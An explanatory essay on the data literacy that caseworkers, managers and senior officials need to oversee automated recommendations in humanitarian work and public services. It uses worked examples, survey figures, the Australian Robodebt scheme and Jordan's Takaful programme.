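# Data literacy for overseeing automated decisions in humanitarian work and public services

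## Automated recommendations, human oversight and data literacy

Aid agencies and public bodies use software to help decide who receives cash or food, which benefit claims need a second look and when to prepare for a flood. The software produces an *automated recommendation*, which may be a score, a ranking, a forecast, a flag or a written summary, and a person then decides what to do. The organisation usually counts on that person to notice when the software is wrong. An *overseer* is anyone who has this job and can, at least in principle, overrule the software. For an overseer, *data literacy* is the ability to read, question, interpret and argue with data, which includes knowing how people made it and what it cannot show.

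### From records to a decision

In an invented example, a city office that pays housing benefit wants to find claims it has overpaid. Its records of past claims include income, rent, the dates on which claimants reported a change, and the results of earlier reviews. Clerks typed in some of this data, claimants entered some, and the tax authority supplied the rest.

An analyst fits a model to these records, which means a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded facts best predict a chosen outcome, the *target variable*. The office cares about every overpayment, but nobody has a complete list, so the analyst picks an outcome the records do contain, whether a reviewer marked the claim as overpaid. That outcome is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for one nobody has measured. It depends partly on whose claims the reviewers chose to open in earlier years.

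Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability, and suppose it uses only two facts:

z = −4 + 0.8 × (changes reported late) + 0.05 × (months since the last review)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A claimant with two late reports, whose last review was 20 months ago, has z = −1.4 and a score of about 0.20. The manager has set the *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a case, at 0.15. The system therefore flags the claim and sends it to a caseworker, who can ask for payslips, suspend the payment or close the matter.

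If the model is sound, a score of 0.20 means that reviewers would mark about one in five such claims as overpaid. It is not the chance that the claimant cheated, since overpayments also result from honest mistakes by claimants or the office. The score also depends on accurate data, and the flag on the caseworker's screen does not show whether the data are correct. If a clerk mistyped a date and one of the two reports was actually on time, the correct z is −2.2 and the correct score is 0.10, well below the threshold.

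### What the overseer sees

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes by how they work, from rules that people write in code to software agents. It separates two classes if the difference between them matters for public values such as accountability and non-discrimination. For someone judging a recommendation, a rougher sorting by what appears on the screen is a better place to start.

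With **fixed rules**, the overseer sees an outcome, such as "eligible" or "duplicate", that follows from conditions somebody wrote down. Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN are public-benefits platforms of this kind. Rystrøm and colleagues report that the platforms' failures typically came from wrongly coded rules or from software that distorted policy. In a much smaller humanitarian example, an aid worker in Yemen told researchers for the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) that the team used an AI tool to create a spreadsheet template that removes duplicate entries from its list of aid recipients. An overseer can check such a system by reading its rules, but a readable rule can still be unfair. For example, a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may catch women on maternity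 leave, even though it doesn't mention sex.

**Predictive scores** assign a number to a person, household or file. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool rates a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, using a logistic regression fitted to past child-welfare records. An auditor can inspect the regression's weights, but even experts cannot follow how a neural network's inputs lead to its score, so they have to test it from outside by varying the inputs. One humanitarian use listed in *Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) is software that helps health workers screen for tuberculosis and cervical cancer in places with few resources. Much like the child-welfare official, the health worker needs to consider what outcome the result predicts and what else they know about the person in front of them.

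**Forecasts** concern a place and a period, and the overseer cannot check them by opening a file. Spencer describes models that predict where floods will strike and with what impact. Aid agencies can use them for *anticipatory action*, which means releasing aid before a predicted crisis once a forecast passes an agreed threshold. Similarly, public health authorities can use epidemic models, which estimate whether and where an outbreak will spread and how many people will fall ill or die.

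**Summaries written by language models** usually come without any number. Aid agencies can use generative AI (software that produces new text or images) to condense requests for proposals or long exchanges between colleagues. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about city regulations, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. No official checked that answer before the reader saw it, so only testing before launch or sampling afterwards could have caught the error. Asking a language model to explain its output is not a reliable check either, because, as Rystrøm and colleagues point out, the explanation need not reflect the actual basis of the output.

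AI agents fit this scheme poorly because they carry out a series of actions instead of producing a single result. The person responsible has to monitor the process as it runs.

### Three overseers and what each decides

The caseworker looks at one file at a time. She decides whether to follow the recommendation, change it or set it aside, and what to ask the claimant first. She often has information the model lacks, such as a letter or a phone call. But in the housing office she sees only flagged claims. An overpaid claim with a score of 0.12 never reaches her, and she cannot tell from her own queue how many such claims there are.

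The **manager** decides whether to buy or build the system, which target variable to accept, and where to set the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.15 to 0.25 would remove the claim in the example from the queue, although no caseworker has judged it. The decision to buy is often the larger one. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that contractors took part in 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies gave development details. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that organisations that buy a general-purpose model may rely on the provider's benchmarks and skip testing on their own task. If the manager cannot ask what the vendor tested and on whom, the vendor in effect makes the manager's decisions.

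The **senior official or donor** is accountable for the system but does not work with its output. They decide whether to fund it, what evidence to require beforehand and when to stop it. The UK government's *Digital and Data essentials for senior civil servants* expects its most senior staff to value good data and to know how to mitigate bias in decisions. In the aid sector, often nobody fills this role in practice. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's 2025 survey, 41% of respondents believed that senior leaders had authority over AI decisions, yet only 21% of the 317 senior leaders who answered reported that their organisation had an AI policy. Some respondents said that, in practice, donors' compliance rules limited their use of AI.

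### Data literacy, statistical literacy and AI literacy

Organisations define data literacy in different ways, and the wording affects what they train people to do. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, runs a Centre for Humanitarian Data. Its data literacy leads, Rogers and Peterson (2019), define data literacy in *How to Build Data Literacy at the UN* as the ability to "read, work with, analyze, and converse with data". They revised this from an MIT publication. The older wording, given in School of Data's *Research Results Part 1*, ends in "argue with data". Rogers and Peterson do not explain the change, but it is a loss for overseers, whose job consists largely of arguing. Other material from the Centre keeps the idea, asking all humanitarians to "interrogate analysis" and to understand how the questions people ask shape the data they get.

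In *Data Literacy*, written for the Canadian public service, Bonikowska, Sanmartin and Frenette (2019) reviewed existing definitions of the term. The most concise one they found is the "ability to derive meaningful information from data", which describes an individual's skill. In their summary, a data-literate person at minimum understands simple statistics, can calculate further with them and uses them to inform decisions. The Centre's definition is more about technical staff and decision-makers understanding each other, and neither definition mentions a model or its output.

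Bonikowska and colleagues also compared five lists of competencies. All five include judging the quality of data and interpreting them, and four include data ethics. Only two include critical thinking, and only two include evaluating decisions or conclusions based on data. A public servant could therefore complete a course built on some of these frameworks and learn to clean a table and draw a chart, but get no practice in disputing a conclusion. The Open Data Institute's *Data literacy and the UK government* (2022) reports a related problem. Officials agreed that data literacy mattered, but they had no consistent definition of it, and their discussions quickly turned to specialist technical skills.

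*Statistical literacy* is narrower. Wikipedia's *Data literacy* article describes it as the ability to read and interpret summary statistics in everyday media, such as graphs, tables and surveys. *AI literacy* has a legal definition in the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to the term. The *AI literacy* guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, quotes the Act's definition as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that let people deploy AI systems in an informed way and be aware of the opportunities, risks and possible harm. The definition covers the companies that provide AI, the *deployers* (the organisations that use it) and the people it affects.

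Reviewing the housing claim requires statistical, data and AI literacy. Reading 0.20 as "about one in five claims like this" is statistical literacy. Asking who reviewed the old claims, and whether anyone checked the dates, is data literacy in the wider sense. Knowing that the flag comes from a fitted model, not a legal rule, and what harm a wrong suspension could do is part of AI literacy. The three overlap most when a person has to judge how far to trust a figure produced by software. Much of the rest of each subject (visualisation, file conversion, writing good prompts) is useful at work but has little bearing on oversight. The Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Foundational Data Literacy Pathway* (2026) now covers data and AI literacy together for staff in both data and non-data roles, which suits oversight better than a course for analysts would.

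### How widely organisations use these systems

The best-known figures for the aid sector come from two online surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training organisation, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that owns an AI platform. The first had 2,539 respondents from 144 countries and territories. The second, reported in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), had 1,729 from more than 120 countries.

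| Share of respondents who | May–June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI tools for work | 93% | 95% |
| use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| consider themselves expert AI users | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| believe AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |
| report a formal AI policy in their organisation | 22% | 23% |

These percentages cover only the people who chose to answer. In 2025 the two organisations recruited through their own networks, newsletters and social media, and anyone who felt connected to the sector could take part. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy warns that its respondents probably have stronger digital skills and a more favourable view of technology than the wider workforce. The 93% is therefore likely to be too high for humanitarians in general, and a change of one or two points between two self-selected samples is not good evidence of a trend. The jump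 in the share who say AI improves decisions is harder to explain by sampling alone, and it came without any rise in self-reported expertise.

Most of this use involves text. In January 2026, fewer than 10% of respondents used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery, while about 30% used agents. However, the surveys measure which tools individuals use, and an aid worker who receives a list of households scored by a central team may not count that as using AI.

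The US federal inventory is the fullest count of AI uses in public services, and its headline figures depend heavily on how they are compiled. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% in a year. Brookings gives a nearly identical total but a rise of 69%, because its 2024 baseline is higher. Its percentages imply about 2,130 uses that year, compared with Government Executive's 1,757. NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed what it reported but had made no major change to what it did. Without NASA in either year, growth from the larger baseline is roughly 50%.

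The inventory also mixes uses at different stages. Nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or had not yet been deployed, and about 9% of all entries were already retired. The inventory omits the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, so the inventory probably misses a good deal of chatbot use. FedScoop reports that an official from that office told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

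Agencies labelled 445 of the listed uses, about 12%, "high-impact", meaning that the output is the "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. This test is hard to apply to automated recommendations, because an agency can always say that a person makes the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be far easier to establish whether the system plays any part in the decision. Overseers may lack information even about uses that carry the label. Brookings found that agencies had not provided some of the required information on risk mitigation for more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses.

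## Why data literacy is argued to be a precondition

If US agencies supplied all the missing risk information on their high-impact systems tomorrow, somebody would still have to understand it. Several authors conclude that data literacy is a precondition of oversight, without which other safeguards achieve little. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

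1. To oversee an automated recommendation, a person must at least be able to detect when it is bad, meaning wrong or unsuitable as a basis for the decision.
2. To detect a bad recommendation, the person must know what would make it bad.
3. Knowing what would make it bad is largely knowing about data: where the records came from, whom they leave out, what the target variable stands for and how often the system errs.
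4. Therefore an overseer needs data literacy.

The first premise is true almost by definition. A caseworker who approves every flag because she cannot tell good ones from bad ones is not overseeing the system.

The second premise holds better for some errors than for others. In the housing office, a caseworker who has a claimant's payslips may see that there was no overpayment, even if she knows nothing about the model. But this works for only one file at a time, and only when she has the right document. To judge whether the same fault affects the next hundred flags, she needs to know its cause. If she knows that clerks type in the reporting dates, and that one wrong date can double a score from 0.10 to 0.20, she can ask someone to check the dates in all the flagged files.

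The word "largely" is important in the third premise because a rule can be unlawful or unjust even when the data are perfect, like the rule that cuts off women on maternity leave. An official has to know the law or the people affected to spot that problem. Data literacy includes asking what a figure cannot show, but it doesn't include knowing social security law, and the Australian case below depended on both.

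### Disclosure and evidence

The argument has consequences for two things that public bodies and aid agencies often promise, transparency and evidence-based decisions.

Disclosure produces transparency only if someone can understand what the organisation discloses. Suppose the city publishes all the weights of its housing model, and an official takes the weight of 0.8 for late reports to mean that 80% of people who report late have been overpaid. The weight actually means that each late report multiplies the odds of an overpayment finding by about 2.2 (e^0.8).

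If a donor picks one of two targeting models for its higher accuracy figure but cannot judge what the figure measures, or which kinds of error it does not show, the choice rests on trust in whoever produced the figure, even though the donor may describe it as evidence-based.

The Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group, an open group of data scientists, aid workers and ethics advocates, first met in June 2018. The group's *A Framework for the Ethical Use of Advanced Data Science Methods*, published in April 2020, lists the priorities from that meeting. One was to "enhance the data literacy among end-users", by which the group meant decision-makers in governments, aid agencies and donor organisations. Another was to tackle over-reliance on models.

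The group paired literacy with better communication of model results, and its account of transparency also gives duties to developers as well as users. It asks for *legibility*, meaning that "audiences with limited technical capacity" can understand how an algorithm works and what it produces. A developer can therefore close part of the gap in understanding by writing a clearer document or choosing a simpler model. The group also warns that even when a person makes the final decision, they may be relying on evidence that AI has processed. It wants developers to explain a model's objectives and limits so that later decisions rest on "a solid understanding of the results in hand".

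The framework also includes a question for anyone who relies on such a tool: "How many errors are acceptable to you?" In its example, a model wrongly reports a food shortage in one community, which wastes food and money, and misses a real shortage in another, which can kill people. A decision-maker who has seen only an overall accuracy figure cannot answer this question, because the figure does not separate the two mistakes.

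More recent authors make stronger claims for literacy. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) calls AI literacy "the connective tissue of AI governance" and says that it "turns transparency into understanding". The paper defends the EU's AI Act and asserts this link without testing it. Madigan Johnson of Data Friendly Space uses the same image in *The Humanitarian AI paradox in 2026* (2026), a Humanitarian Leadership Academy podcast episode. She argues that a written AI policy does not help if the staff who should apply it don't understand the tools or how to put the policy into practice. Johnson's organisation had just helped to build a course on the subject, so she is not neutral, but her point applies the disclosure argument inside an organisation.

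### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of the argument because understanding its central error requires only the ability to divide by 26. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services (DHS) used an automated process to recover benefits it suspected it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The process was a system of fixed rules, in the terms used earlier.

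The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people connected with the scheme, describes the procedure. The system took a person's annual employment income from tax office records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported. Anyone who failed to show this received a demand for repayment.

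Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year (all amounts are in Australian dollars). They then lose the job and draw benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings reported to DHS | none due | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging ($26,000 ÷ 26) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
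| Apparent undeclared earnings | not on benefit | $1,000 |

The system calculates that the person had $13,000 of apparently hidden income over the 13 fortnights on benefit. The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Someone earning $1,000 a fortnight would be entitled to only $50, so the system calculates that DHS overpaid by $450 each fortnight, or $5,850 in all, when the person actually owes nothing.

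The tax figure in this example is correct, the claimant's reports are honest and the division is right. The mistake is to treat a yearly total as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The claimant did not earn the average of $1,000 in any fortnight of the year.

Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same invented rates, someone who is on benefit all year, earns $2,600 in a single fortnight and hides it owes $500, because they should have received nothing for that fortnight. Averaged over the year, their earnings are $100 a fortnight, which is too low to reduce the benefit, so the system finds no debt. Averaging is reliable only for people whose income hardly changes, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary.

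#### Who understood the flaw

Officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled benefits policy, saw the problem before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes their warnings, drawing on the Royal Commission's findings. In November 2014, David Mason, an acting director at DSS, wrote in an email that the averaging method was "flawed" because the law required the government to assess employment income fortnight by fortnight. In January 2015, his colleague Murray Kimber said that using the income data this way would require a change in the law. The same month, Andrew Whitecross, another DSS manager, told DHS by email that his department did not support the proposal, which was probably unlawful.

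DSS's own lawyers had reached a similar view in November 2014. *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ, reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS passed this legal advice to DHS at the time. But DHS knew DSS's position by February 2015, when its officials wrote in a briefing for ministers that DSS had advised that legislation would be needed. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that officials should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

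Two weeks later the warning had disappeared, according to the Royal Commission's account quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the latest settlement with the scheme's victims. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging or legal risk and stated that no legislation was required. It also falsely claimed that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet's spending committee approved the measure on 25 March.

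Some people involved seem not to have understood what averaging could prove. Lawyers who later gave internal advice apparently assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The Royal Commission called this "an extraordinary assumption" in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an advocacy group. In the example above, the assumption would make a truthful person liable to a penalty as well as a false debt.

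#### Why the scheme continued

Pressure to save money and act quickly helps explain how the measure got through. The government expected the wider budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from income matching. According to The Mandarin, Jason Ryman, a director at DHS, had reservations about the proposal but felt rushed to advance it. In the Royal Commission's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes describes public servants going to great lengths to please ministers who wanted savings, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

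The averaging had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and DHS paused the process in January 2017. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April that it complied with the law, and DHS then resumed the process. The Royal Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office, including by implying that DHS had changed its use of averaging after DSS raised concerns.

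The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers in 2015, and that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but found too little admissible evidence for criminal charges. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS.

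The government also kept using averaging despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected it as proof of a debt. It stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the process were unlawful.

#### The numbers and the compensation

By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered roughly $751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach notes that it took some of this money from later benefit payments and people's bank accounts. He also refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts.

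A first settlement in 2021 paid out about $112 million. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second, under which the government pays up to $548.5 million more, including up to $475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. Those who lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed $1,750 without proving further harm. Others can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them loss. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a close relative or partner died, if the debt contributed materially to the death. The court heard estimates that the fixed payments will finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028.

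#### What Robodebt means for the argument

The case supports the second and third premises. The officials who objected knew that a yearly total does not show the amount for a given fortnight, and that the law required fortnightly amounts. An official who knew only one of these facts could have missed the problem.

Several officials, though, understood the scheme's flaw and objected in writing, and it went ahead anyway, so it would be wrong to blame the scheme on officials being bad with data. Cabinet ministers never saw the word "averaging" in the proposal they approved. A minister with good data literacy might have asked how a department with yearly tax figures could know anyone's fortnightly income, but an official willing to mislead Cabinet could have given a misleading answer.

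The recipients had to do the checking that DHS should have done. They had to find the error in a government calculation and prove it, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

### Objections

#### Expertise can be delegated

Perhaps a minister can use models safely without understanding them, just as people fly safely without understanding aircraft engines. The organisation can hire statisticians and lawyers and follow their advice. Aid agencies often have to rely on others in this way. The Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group expects them to depend heavily on outside partners because they are unlikely to have all the necessary skills in-house.

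Someone who relies entirely on experts has little chance of telling an honest opinion from one written to order, and Robodebt shows how this can go wrong. DSS had experts who were right in 2014. But Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) recounts the Royal Commission's finding that the legal teams in both departments were "compromised". In September 2017 the DSS team sought advice to justify averaging when others were already questioning its legality. The National Anti-Corruption Commission records the Royal Commission's further finding that a 2017 legal advice was incorrect and that the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

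Agencies also cannot leave the whole job to experts. A statistician can estimate how many hungry communities a model will miss, but the agency still has to decide how many misses it will accept, and it has to understand the estimate to do that.

So an overseer who delegates needs less data literacy, but still needs some. Johnson sets about the right standard when she says that AI literacy "isn't about making everyone an expert". She wants people to know enough to ask whether they should trust an output and what would happen if it were wrong. In the Robodebt case, it would have been enough for a minister or manager to ask "what did this person earn in this fortnight, and how do we know?" and insist on a straight answer.

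#### Knowledge is useless without authority

Mason, Kimber and Whitecross had the knowledge but lacked the power to stop the scheme. A caseworker who can explain exactly why a score is wrong may still have to process the case if her manager counts overrides against her. Eguiluz and colleagues warn that overseers without "adequate training, competence or authority" could be worse than none, because their presence makes the system look legitimate. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the title term for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a "human in the loop". They ask what that person can see, when the person can step in and whether stepping in has any meaningful effect.

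This objection shows that training is not enough, but training still matters. A manager who has the power to stop a scheme will leave it running if they cannot recognise a reason to stop it.

A written warning can also serve as evidence later, which the objection overlooks. Documents that the Royal Commission made public gave the Robodebt claimants grounds to allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Beach describes how this led to a challenge to the 2021 settlement and then to a much larger settlement in 2026. The documents came out far too late to prevent the harm, but they made it possible to hold the government to account for it.

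#### Talk of literacy shifts the blame

An organisation that says its staff need better data skills implies that the staff are the problem. It can then put everyone through a short course, leave the faulty system in place and blame the caseworker for the next wrong decision. Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms whom Wilson and colleagues quote, has criticised oversight policies for letting agencies escape accountability in a similar way.

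People who promote literacy recognise the danger. Johnson objects to treating AI literacy "as an individual problem to solve" and says that staff who are behind often work for organisations that haven't given them the conditions to learn. The podcast's host, Ka Man Parkinson, cites a survey in which 39% of respondents from UN agencies reported an AI policy, compared with 13% of those from local organisations. She thinks the better-funded organisations should support the others. A fieldworker at a small local charity has little control over its funding, its AI policy or the conditions it provides for learning.

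The argument in premises leaves open who has to provide the knowledge. The fairest reading is that an organisation that makes someone responsible for checking a score must give that person the training, as well as the time and documents to use it. The Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group likewise wants data scientists, donors and the organisations that authorise a project to discuss how they will share responsibility.

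The objection still applies to how some people might describe Robodebt. Calling it a failure of data literacy would excuse officials who, according to the Royal Commission, acted dishonestly. It would also be unfair to the recipients, most of whom knew what they had earned.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The premises support only a limited form of the claim that data literacy is a necessary condition for oversight. At least one person with a real say over the system must understand its data well enough to recognise a systematic fault, though not every overseer needs to. A Robodebt recipient who had kept the right payslips could disprove a debt without learning about the averaging method behind it. But that left it in place for hundreds of thousands of other people, and someone had to understand the method to challenge it.

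Literacy is not *sufficient*, as the DSS officials' experience shows. None of the authors above argues that it is, but an agency acts as if it were when a training course is its only safeguard.

The claim that literacy is *helpful* is more modest, and it matters more to an agency with a limited budget. Such an agency needs to know how many more bad recommendations its staff would catch after training, and whether the money would do more good if spent on cleaner records or an independent reviewer. In *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, the closest work to a survey of the field, Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 studies, asked 21 experts to comment and identified 13 challenges for governments that want to adopt AI responsibly. These include a lack of data and AI literacy among officials and the public, poor data quality, weak governance and high costs. The list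 is good evidence that researchers regard a lack of literacy as a real obstacle, but Nikiforova and colleagues did not measure how much each challenge matters, leaving that to future case studies and surveys. To find out how much training improves oversight, researchers would have to give the same recommendations, some of them wrong, to people with and without training and count the errors each group catches.

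## Checking where the data come from and whom they leave out

Like the check on the housing office's mistyped dates, most checks on data start by asking how a figure came to exist, and the answer suggests what may be wrong with it. Five questions cover most of what needs checking. Who collected the data, when and for what purpose? Who is missing? What does the target variable measure? Which proxies stand in for what? At what level do the data combine people or places? Asking them in this order makes sense because an early fault can make the later questions pointless. For example, if a summary about Myanmar contains figures for Cameroon, how well it groups them hardly matters.

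### Who collected the data, when and for what purpose

In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham explain that before any software predicts a family's needs, somebody has already turned the family's experience into a survey answer, a GPS position, a photograph or a "vulnerability" category. They co-founded KoboToolbox, a platform that aid agencies use to run surveys, and they warn that organisations can reuse such records for purposes nobody had in mind when collecting them. Suppose engineers ask families where they fetch water to decide where to dig new wells, and a model later uses the answers to rank the same families for cash aid. The answers may be accurate, but a family with a tap and heavy debts had no reason to mention the debts.

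Old records cause similar problems. Development Pathways, a think tank whose work Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on, gives the example of a household that an agency surveys in 2010 and assesses for a programme in 2015 using the same answers. If an earner died in between, the household's score would not change.

A fluent summary by a language model can hide a bad source. GANNET SituationHub, a system from Data Friendly Space, writes overviews of crises using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes the overview from them. After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the system automatically took in media reports that turned out to be government propaganda. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, which supplies maps and data to aid agencies, spotted the reports in a manual review,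 and Data Friendly Space then excluded them.

This account comes from *Beyond the algorithm*, which Mahanta and Johnson wrote for the developer, Data Friendly Space. They first write that staff excluded the propaganda from the analysis meant to inform aid decisions, but later that it "entered analytical output before human detection caught it". Both could be true if the output was an unpublished draft, but they don't say whether it was. They also give no count of errors, so readers can't tell how typical the incident was. Still, a developer has little reason to invent failures of its own product, so the errors are easier to believe than the article's conclusion that the approach works.

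Mahanta and Johnson write that people choose every source the system can use. Even so, the system took in propaganda that imitated the wording and layout of ordinary crisis updates. Mistakes in how it stored and tagged documents also led it to credit a UNICEF appeal with information that came from a similar report on Cameroon. Anyone could have caught this error by looking for the information in the cited appeal, but recognising the propaganda took someone who knew Myanmar's media.

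People who supply data sometimes have to change their answers to fit a form. Human Rights Watch investigated Takaful, Jordan's largest cash transfer programme, which the National Aid Fund runs with World Bank finance. The Fund first checks which households are eligible, then ranks those households using an algorithm that estimates their income and wealth from 57 indicators. Most of the data come from 37 government agencies, and applicants enter the rest, including some of their income and living costs.

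Several applicants told Human Rights Watch that the online form rejected them if their costs were higher than their income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month (about $350) and had costs of 460. He could apply only after reporting lower costs. A man who had lost his job entered a false income of 300 dinars to get past the error message. In all, ten applicants described making changes like these.

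The National Aid Fund disputed this and said that costs may exceed income by about 20%. It introduced the limit after an audit found people declaring no income and high costs. Even under this rule, Abdelhameed could have declared only about 300 of his 460 dinars in costs. A false income can also hurt the applicant, because the algorithm uses the declared figure whenever it is higher than its own estimate. If the algorithm estimates 200 dinars for a household and the applicant has written 300 to get past the form, the system ranks the household on 300. An official who opens the file sees a plausible budget and no sign that the form forced the applicant to make it up.

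### Who is missing

A dataset has no rows for the people it leaves out, so to find them an overseer has to compare the records with a list of the people or places the dataset should cover.

After the Myanmar earthquake, internet blackouts kept some places from reporting anything. Eco-Business' *In Myanmar, internet shutdowns hinder earthquake aid response* quotes Gus, a member of the civil disobedience movement, who needed more than 24 hours to learn that the earthquake had struck beyond his own area. He said help took three days to reach his town because of the lack of communications. Satellite images can fill part of such a gap, but a member of the Information Management Unit told UNDP that the team also needed reports from people on the ground. Images also mostly show physical damage. In *When the ground shakes in a fractured state*, See, Opdyke and Banki (2025) argue that aid agencies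 in Myanmar must look beyond the visible effects of the earthquake to the hardships that had built up before it.

The usual mistake is to assume that places that send no reports are undamaged. Suppose an earthquake hits a region of 40 townships, 30 of them send reports, and 12 of those report severe damage. A map that colours only the 12 suggests that 30% of the townships are badly hit. But any of the ten that sent no reports could be badly hit too, so the true share is between 12 and 22 out of 40, or 30% to 55%. Those ten may well be worse off than the rest, because the earthquake may have cut their connections. An overseer can ask for the map to show them in a separate colour without knowing any statistics.

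People can also be missing from a record that looks complete. Takaful's algorithm gives priority to larger households but counts only their Jordanian members. Jordanian men can pass their citizenship to a foreign spouse and to their children, but Jordanian women, with narrow exceptions, cannot. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children therefore counts as a household of one.

Human Rights Watch interviewed Hiba, a woman in this position whose husband is Syrian. Early in the pandemic she received two payments of 136 dinars under an emergency version of the programme that accepted such families. Later versions excluded her family. Even if the algorithm selected her now, she would get only the minimum of 40 dinars a month. The National Aid Fund confirmed the rule and pointed to a separate Islamic charity fund open to families without a national ID. According to Human Rights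 Watch, that fund reaches few of the people who need it and usually pays little.

The rule is a policy choice rather than a data error, so better records would not fix it. A caseworker could still notice it when meeting a family of five whose file lists a household size of one.

Other people never enter the records because they never apply. Aseel, a factory worker who has helped many families with their applications, told Human Rights Watch that the people who most need the money have no internet or don't know how to apply. The National Aid Fund has 68 branches, 290 registration centres and a mobile registration service for remote areas, which should help these people apply. The number of poor households that never applied is one of the more useful figures a donor could ask for.

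Language models can now fill such gaps with invented respondents. Vinck and Pham describe the temptation to ask a model how a displaced community would probably respond, because that costs less than a real consultation. The resulting data look complete even though nobody in the community has answered. Vinck and Pham are themselves adding AI to KoboToolbox for jobs such as transcription and translation, so they object to this use, not to AI in general. An overseer should ask how many of the responses came from real people.

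### What the target variable measures

The housing office's target variable is a reviewer's finding of overpayment, which exists only for claims that someone opened. This can badly distort the model's predictions. Suppose two areas have the same number of wrong claims, and inspectors pick claims at random and recognise every wrong one they inspect, but they visit one area far more often.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 |
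|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong claims | 50 | 50 |
| Claims that inspectors check | 400 | 100 |
| Wrong claims they find | 20 | 5 |
| Findings as a share of all claims | 2% | 0.5% |
| Findings as a share of checked claims | 5% | 5% |

An analyst who labels every claim either "found wrong" or "correct" will label 30 wrong claims from Area 1 and 45 from Area 2 "correct", because nobody inspected them. A model that uses the area as an input then gives claims from Area 1 four times the risk of claims from Area 2, although 5% of claims are wrong in both areas. This is an example of *label bias*, in which the recorded outcomes are wrong in a way that differs between groups.

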